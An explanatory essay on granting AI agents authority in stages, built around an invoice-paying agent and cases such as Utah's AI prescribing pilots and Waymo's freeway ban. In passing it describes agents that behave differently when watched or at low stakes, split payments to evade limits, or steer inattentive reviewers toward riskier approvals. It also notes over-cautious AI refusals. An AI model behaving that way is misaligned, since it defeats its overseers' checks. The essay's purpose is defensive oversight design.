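A certificate shows how the invoice agent did in somebody else's test. The firm can run its own test through staged delegation, which means giving the agent a little of the real work at first and more authority after each step it performs well. Learner drivers and new doctors start this way, and in 2026 regulators were applying the same idea to AI systems that prescribe medicine and drive taxis.

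### Why it helps to start small

*Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson, 1999) models two partners who each fear the other may be a cheat. They agree on the stakes, and each then chooses whether to cooperate or betray. In the best arrangements, the partners generally begin with low stakes and raise them over time. Cheats soon reveal themselves, and two honest partners can work together no matter how suspicious they were at first.

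A firm can benefit from giving a new agent a little authority even if it strongly suspects that the operator is dishonest. Suppose an honest operator would save the firm $1,000 over the years, while a dishonest one would steal as much as it could in the first month. The firm thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the operator is dishonest. If it limits the agent to $10,000, it would lose $8,900 on average. If it limits the agent to $100, it would gain $10 on average.

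This assumes that a thief steals at once, but a patient thief would wait for a higher limit. If the thief values a dollar next month at 95 cents today, waiting pays whenever the limit is about to rise by more than about 5 per cent a month. A schedule slow enough to tempt such a thief into stealing early would take nearly five years to raise the limit from $500 to $10,000. Watson's companion paper, *Starting Small and Renegotiation*, requires that the partners never want to revise their schedule along the way, and under that condition cheats take longer to reveal themselves. A firm has a similar problem if an operator persuades it to raise the limit early.

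Starting small also gives the operator less reason to cheat. As before, the operator has no financial reason to cheat when the possible gain is no more than the chance of being caught times the future income and bond at risk. The firm has little control over that income, but it can limit the gain, because the operator can steal only what the agent can reach before someone checks. A newcomer with $600 of income at risk, no bond and an 80 per cent chance of being caught has no financial reason to steal $480 or less. If other clients also start newcomers on low limits, an operator that returns under a new name has to spend months on small jobs again. Those months are a form of newcomers' dues, and they make the old name more valuable.

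### Learner drivers and junior doctors

Graduated driving licences give teenagers authority in stages. Learners may drive only with an experienced adult beside them. In the next stage they may drive alone, but usually not late at night or with several teenage passengers. The restrictions end after a set time or at a certain age.

A 2011 Cochrane review by Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling covered 34 studies of graduated driver licensing. Among 16-year-olds, crashes per head fell by a median of 15.5 per cent in the first year, and crashes causing injury by 21 per cent. Masten, Foss and Marshall compared American states over time in a *JAMA* paper the same year. Where the rules restricted both night driving and passengers, 16-year-old drivers had 26 per cent fewer fatal crashes than where there was no scheme, but 18-year-olds had 12 per cent more.

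The 18-year-olds may have had too little practice in the conditions the rules kept them out of. Some may also have waited until 18 to get a license, when many states let them skip the stages. Either could happen with AI agents. An agent that has paid only $100 invoices has shown little about how it handles $5,000 ones. An operator can also look for clients who don't require a trial.

Much of the benefit of staged licensing at 16 probably comes from less driving at dangerous times rather than from better driving. A limit on the invoice agent would likewise reduce the firm's losses even if the firm learned nothing from the trial. Learners seldom crash with an adult beside them, but their risk jumps when they first drive alone. An agent's clean record under supervision is therefore weaker evidence of how it will work unsupervised than one might expect from the number of cases.

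Hospitals give junior doctors authority one task at a time. In 2005 the medical educator Olle ten Cate proposed dividing medical work into activities that a supervisor can entrust to a trainee separately. For each activity, the trainee moves from watching, to acting with a supervisor in the room, to acting with one available to help, to acting alone, and finally to supervising others. A trainee may be trusted to put in a drip alone long before they are trusted to remove an appendix alone.

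More supervision does not always produce a measurable improvement. In a trial at Massachusetts General Hospital (Finn et al., 2018), senior doctors either joined the trainees' daily rounds or stayed available if needed. There were about 91 medical errors per 1,000 patient-days when they joined and 108 when they did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The most junior doctors also spoke less when a senior doctor was there.

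Trainee doctors learn from being corrected, but an AI agent may repeat a mistake unless its operator changes the agent. So the stages mainly improve the firm's knowledge of the agent rather than the agent itself.

### Levels of autonomy

A schedule needs some way to describe how much an agent may do alone. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by what is left for the user to do. For the firm's clerk, they would look roughly like this:

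1. *Operator* (here the person at the controls, not the company that runs the agent): the clerk pays the invoices and asks the agent for help.
2. *Collaborator*: the clerk and the agent share the invoices, and the clerk can take over any of them.
3. *Consultant*: the agent does the work but asks the clerk's advice, for instance about which supplier to pay first.
4. *Approver*: the agent asks only when it is stuck or when an action needs a signature.
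5. *Observer*: the clerk can read the log and switch the agent off, but nothing else.

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design choice, separate from its ability, so a very capable agent can still have to ask before every payment. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that some other scales grade an agent by its performance, or by its own role instead of the user's, so "Level 3" means little unless one knows the scale. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) warns that without agreed grades, rules may treat very different agents alike, which would burden some needlessly and leave others with too little oversight.

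Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates, which would set the highest level of autonomy an agent may have with a given model, instructions, tools and setting. The developer would submit the agent to an outside body with evidence that it stays at or below that level, and the body would run its own tests. A new tool or setting would require renewing the certificate, though a minor change might need only a quick review.

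One proposal for finding an agent's level is to test it first without any help. If it falls short of a pass mark, a person gives it approvals, then advice, and so on until it passes. This measures how little help the agent needs, but the firm also needs to know how much damage the remaining failures could do. With a pass mark of 95 per cent, an agent could qualify for the highest level and still pay one invoice in 20 wrongly. The levels also don't account for how much money an agent controls. An agent that works alone with $480 can do less damage than one that asks for advice but can send $10,000, so the firm has to limit both an agent's level and the money it can spend.

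*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as a series of decisions that should change with circumstances. In its framework, handing over a task involves transferring authority and responsibility, specifying roles and limits, and having a way to establish trust. The framework also covers agents that delegate to other agents. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol, implements some of these ideas in software. It puts each request through eight fixed checks and has a queue for human review. The firm's payment limits could be checks of this kind, since applying them takes no judgement, and cases that need judgement could go to the queue.

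### How users loosen control

Most people give agents more freedom without a formal schedule. Anthropic examined this for its coding agent, Claude Code, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 or more sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. They seem to have switched from checking each step to watching for problems.

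This may be sensible for code, which a programmer can usually restore to an earlier version, but it would be riskier for bank transfers. The people who reach 750 sessions are those the agent served well enough that they kept using it, so other users may not be right to trust it as much.

The longest sessions grew steadily from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, with no jump when a new model came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that models could already handle more freedom than users gave them. The steady growth also suggests that users did not go back to close supervision each time the model changed.

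### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah has a more formal system. On 5 October 2026, the start-up Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which an AI prescribes creams and other topical treatments for mild to moderate acne, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The AI can choose only from an approved list and cannot prescribe pills. The system blocks or refers patients who are under 18, are pregnant or have severe acne.

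The stages below combine the rules in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* with the company's description, as reported in Lund's *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* (2026). The last two columns assume one prescription per patient. The failure rates are upper 95 per cent bounds calculated with the rule of three.

| Stage | Doctors' review | Highest plausible failure rate if every reviewed case is clean | Chance that the reviewed cases include no instance of a one-in-1,000 problem |
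|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two doctors approve each prescription before it goes out | 3% | 90% |
| Up to 500 patients | A doctor reviews each prescription afterwards, at least weekly | 0.6% | 61% |
| Later patients, supposing 1,000 a month | A doctor reviews a sample of at least 10% each month | 3% for that month | 90% |

Accounts of the pilot differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one doctor in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly samples in the third. Sampling weekly instead of monthly would reveal a new fault sooner, but finding rare faults depends more on the total number of cases reviewed.

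To advance, the AI needs 95 per cent agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. If doctors would disagree with the AI 8 per cent of the time in the long run, it still has an 18 per cent chance of meeting the agreement standard in its first 100 cases, with no more than five disagreements. An AI whose long-run agreement rate is exactly 95 per cent has a 38 per cent chance of missing the standard over the same number of cases.

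Agreement also shows only that the doctors would have made the same choice from the same photographs and answers. Acne creams often take two or three months to work, so a four-week stage cannot show whether patients got better. The doctors are not entirely independent either, because one of those supervising the pilot is Nolla's chief medical adviser.

An earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, shows that an agent's score can depend on how agreement is defined. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the renewals the AI recommended in the first five months. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and in 97 per cent of cases at least one of the two approved. Doctronic would fail a 95 per cent standard like Nolla's on the first figure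 and pass it on the second. The doctors also thought that 31 per cent of the AI's refusals were too cautious. The company said it could tune the system to approve more, but the 91 per cent figure would then describe the system before the change.

The record also covers only part of the demand. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests it received from January to September. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that outside testers found weaknesses when users deliberately tried to mislead the system, although the state judged that its safeguards greatly limited the risk to typical users.

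Utah later tightened the rule for moving Doctronic's AI to the second phase of its pilot. The rule first required 250 prescriptions in total, and now requires 250 in each group of medicines. If there were ten groups of equal size, the old rule would have provided only 25 cases in each. Even with no failures in those 25 cases, the group's true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 11 per cent. The state's Medical Licensing Board, which learned of the pilot only after it had started, had called for its suspension in April. The board now has a working group that reviews proposals.

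Utah combines the stages with other safeguards. Every prescription goes out under a doctor's licence, and the companies need insurance or enough money to cover claims themselves. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for medical harm. Nolla must report any severe adverse event within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to reviewing every prescription. The company therefore has something to lose at every stage, including the last, when doctors no longer see most of its prescriptions.

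### How Waymo lost access to freeways

A regulator can also take back part of an agent's authority. Waymo runs driverless taxis, and on 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from the state's freeways. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The department said Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures.

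Waymo said the construction incident caused no collisions or injuries. It then paused freeway rides in its other markets too, its second such halt of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Its cars had been able to use freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). California's freeway ban covers driverless testing as well as passenger service (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026) and will last until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). The cars continued to serve city streets.

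Waymo's own safety analyses had found that its cars were involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. But an overall average can hide a fault in a situation that makes up a tiny share of the miles. The department acted without waiting for a crash, and it withdrew only the permission that the incidents called into question.

The boundary is imperfect, because city streets have construction zones too. But mistakes at freeway speed are more likely to kill someone, so the same fault can justify a ban on freeways but not on city streets. The ban also covers all of Waymo's cars, which makes sense if they run the same software, since three cars drove into the same closure and others would probably have done so too.

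### A schedule for the invoice agent

The firm could combine these ideas in a schedule like the one below. It assumes 40 invoices a month, most for about $100, and a bank that enforces the limits.

| Stage | What the agent may do | What the firm checks | What moves the agent up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Test | Nothing with real money | Its decisions on 500 stored invoices and 60 forgeries that the operator has not seen | It rejects every forgery, and the clerk finds no serious error where its decisions differ from the old ones |
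| B. Approval | Prepare payments | The clerk approves each one | 100 payments without a serious mistake |
| C. Small payments | Pay listed suppliers up to $250 each and $480 a week | The clerk checks every payment within a week | Another 100 clean payments, made alone, and a bond of at least $2,525 |
| D. Routine payments | Pay listed suppliers up to $1,000 each and $2,500 a week | The clerk compares the bank statement with the supplier list weekly and checks a random tenth of payments in full | No further stage |

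At every stage, a person approves each payment to a new supplier or a changed bank account, because forgers are most likely to target these payments and mistakes are hard to reverse. The $480 limit is the largest amount that a new agent has no reason to steal when it hasn't posted a bond. By the same calculation, a $2,500 limit requires the bond, which must cover this client and no others.

An agent that gets one payment in 50 wrong has a 13 per cent chance of passing stage B and less than a 2 per cent chance of passing both B and C. One that gets one in 1,000 wrong has an 82 per cent chance of passing both at the first attempt. So the rule stops most careless agents, but it also delays nearly one good agent in five.

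How far the agent is demoted should depend on the kind of mistake. If it pays a wrong account or accepts a forgery, it goes back to stage B for everything, even if the bank blocks the payment. After a lesser mistake, such as a duplicate payment, it goes down one stage for that supplier or type of invoice only. If it tries to get round a limit, for example by splitting one payment into several, the firm suspends its login until the operator can explain why.

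How much an update resets depends on what changed:

- After a change of model, the agent repeats stage A and then needs 50 approved payments before it gets its old limits back. This gives the old record some weight but not full weight.
- After a change to its instructions, it repeats stage A. It keeps its stage if its decisions on forgeries and changed bank details are all the same as before.
- A new tool starts at stage B for whatever it lets the agent do. The agent's other permissions stay the same if it passes stage A again.
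- If the operator gets a new owner, the test results still hold, but the limits drop to stage C until the firm knows what the new owner stands to lose.

### Rare disasters and rising stakes

The schedule cannot show that the agent handles rare events well. If one invoice in 1,000 is a skilful forgery for $5,000, there is an 82 per cent chance that the 200 payments in stages B and C include none. The forgeries in stage A help, and so does the $1,000 limit, which sends a $5,000 invoice to the clerk however good the agent's record is.

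Starting an agent on small tasks does not protect against some harms. An agent that can read the whole list of suppliers' bank details could leak it in the first week as easily as in the hundredth, so the firm should show the agent only the details it needs for the invoice it is processing. Similarly, Utah's office is less willing to allow a test when the harm from a wrong answer would be greater and harder to undo.

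An agent might also behave well only while little is at stake. Its model could have a fault that appears only with large sums, or it could act differently when it knows that a person will approve each payment. The firm would not discover either problem from a thousand correct payments of $100. The firm can include some large forgeries in stage B, with the bank ready to block them. The bank can also hold payments for approval without telling the agent, so that stages B and C look much the same to the agent. When the agent reaches stage D, the clerk could still approve its first 20 payments above $250. Even if all 20 are correct, the failure rate for such payments could plausibly be as high as 14 per cent.

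An operator that plans to steal knows the schedule and can wait until stage D. The bond and the weekly limit protect the firm from this kind of theft, and the operator's months of good work add almost no protection.

An operator could also try to rush through the stages with trivial work, such as hundreds of one-dollar payments to a company it owns. The firm should therefore count only genuine invoices, for example from at least 20 suppliers, and set a minimum time for each stage, as Utah does. The minimum time also allows for mistakes that take weeks to come to light, such as a payment that never reached the supplier.

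### When the clerk stops checking

Stage B works only if the clerk reads what the agent has prepared. Claude Code's users approved 93 per cent of its requests for permission, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. An attentive reviewer of a good agent would also approve nearly everything, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But people who so rarely find a reason to say no tend to stop looking for one. Feng and colleagues add that an agent with aims of its own could exploit this by gradually getting an inattentive user to approve riskier actions.

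Suppose the clerk notices only 30 per cent of wrong payments. An agent that gets one in 50 wrong then has a 55 per cent chance, instead of 13 per cent, of appearing to complete stage B without a mistake and being promoted.

The firm's owner or accountant can test the clerk by adding ten wrong payments to the queue during stage B and requiring the clerk to catch at least eight. A clerk who notices 90 per cent of mistakes has a 93 per cent chance of passing, while one who notices 30 per cent has almost no chance. If the clerk fails, the 100 approved payments should not count.

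### What supervision costs

Checking 40 invoices a month at six minutes each costs about $97 in wages. Stage B takes two and a half months. Stage C takes nearly six, because the weekly limit allows only about four payments of $100. If the clerk needs 15 minutes to handle each invoice without the agent, the work now costs $244 a month. During stages B and C, the firm would pay $297 a month for the agent and the checking, so it would be about $440 worse off by the time the agent reached stage D.

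In stage D, supervision costs about $30 a month and the firm saves $14, so recovering the $440 would take more than two and a half years. If a change of model returned the agent to full approval for 50 payments, the firm would lose another six months' savings. At this price, the offer is barely worth accepting for a firm of this size, even if the agent is excellent.

The number of clean cases needed to show a given failure rate does not depend on the client's size, so a company with 4,000 invoices a month could complete the 100 approved payments in a day. Staged delegation therefore suits large clients better than small ones. Small firms could narrow the gap by sharing results, provided they use the same configuration and have similar invoices. Ten such firms would each need to approve only ten payments to reach 100 in total, though each would still need its own limit and bond.
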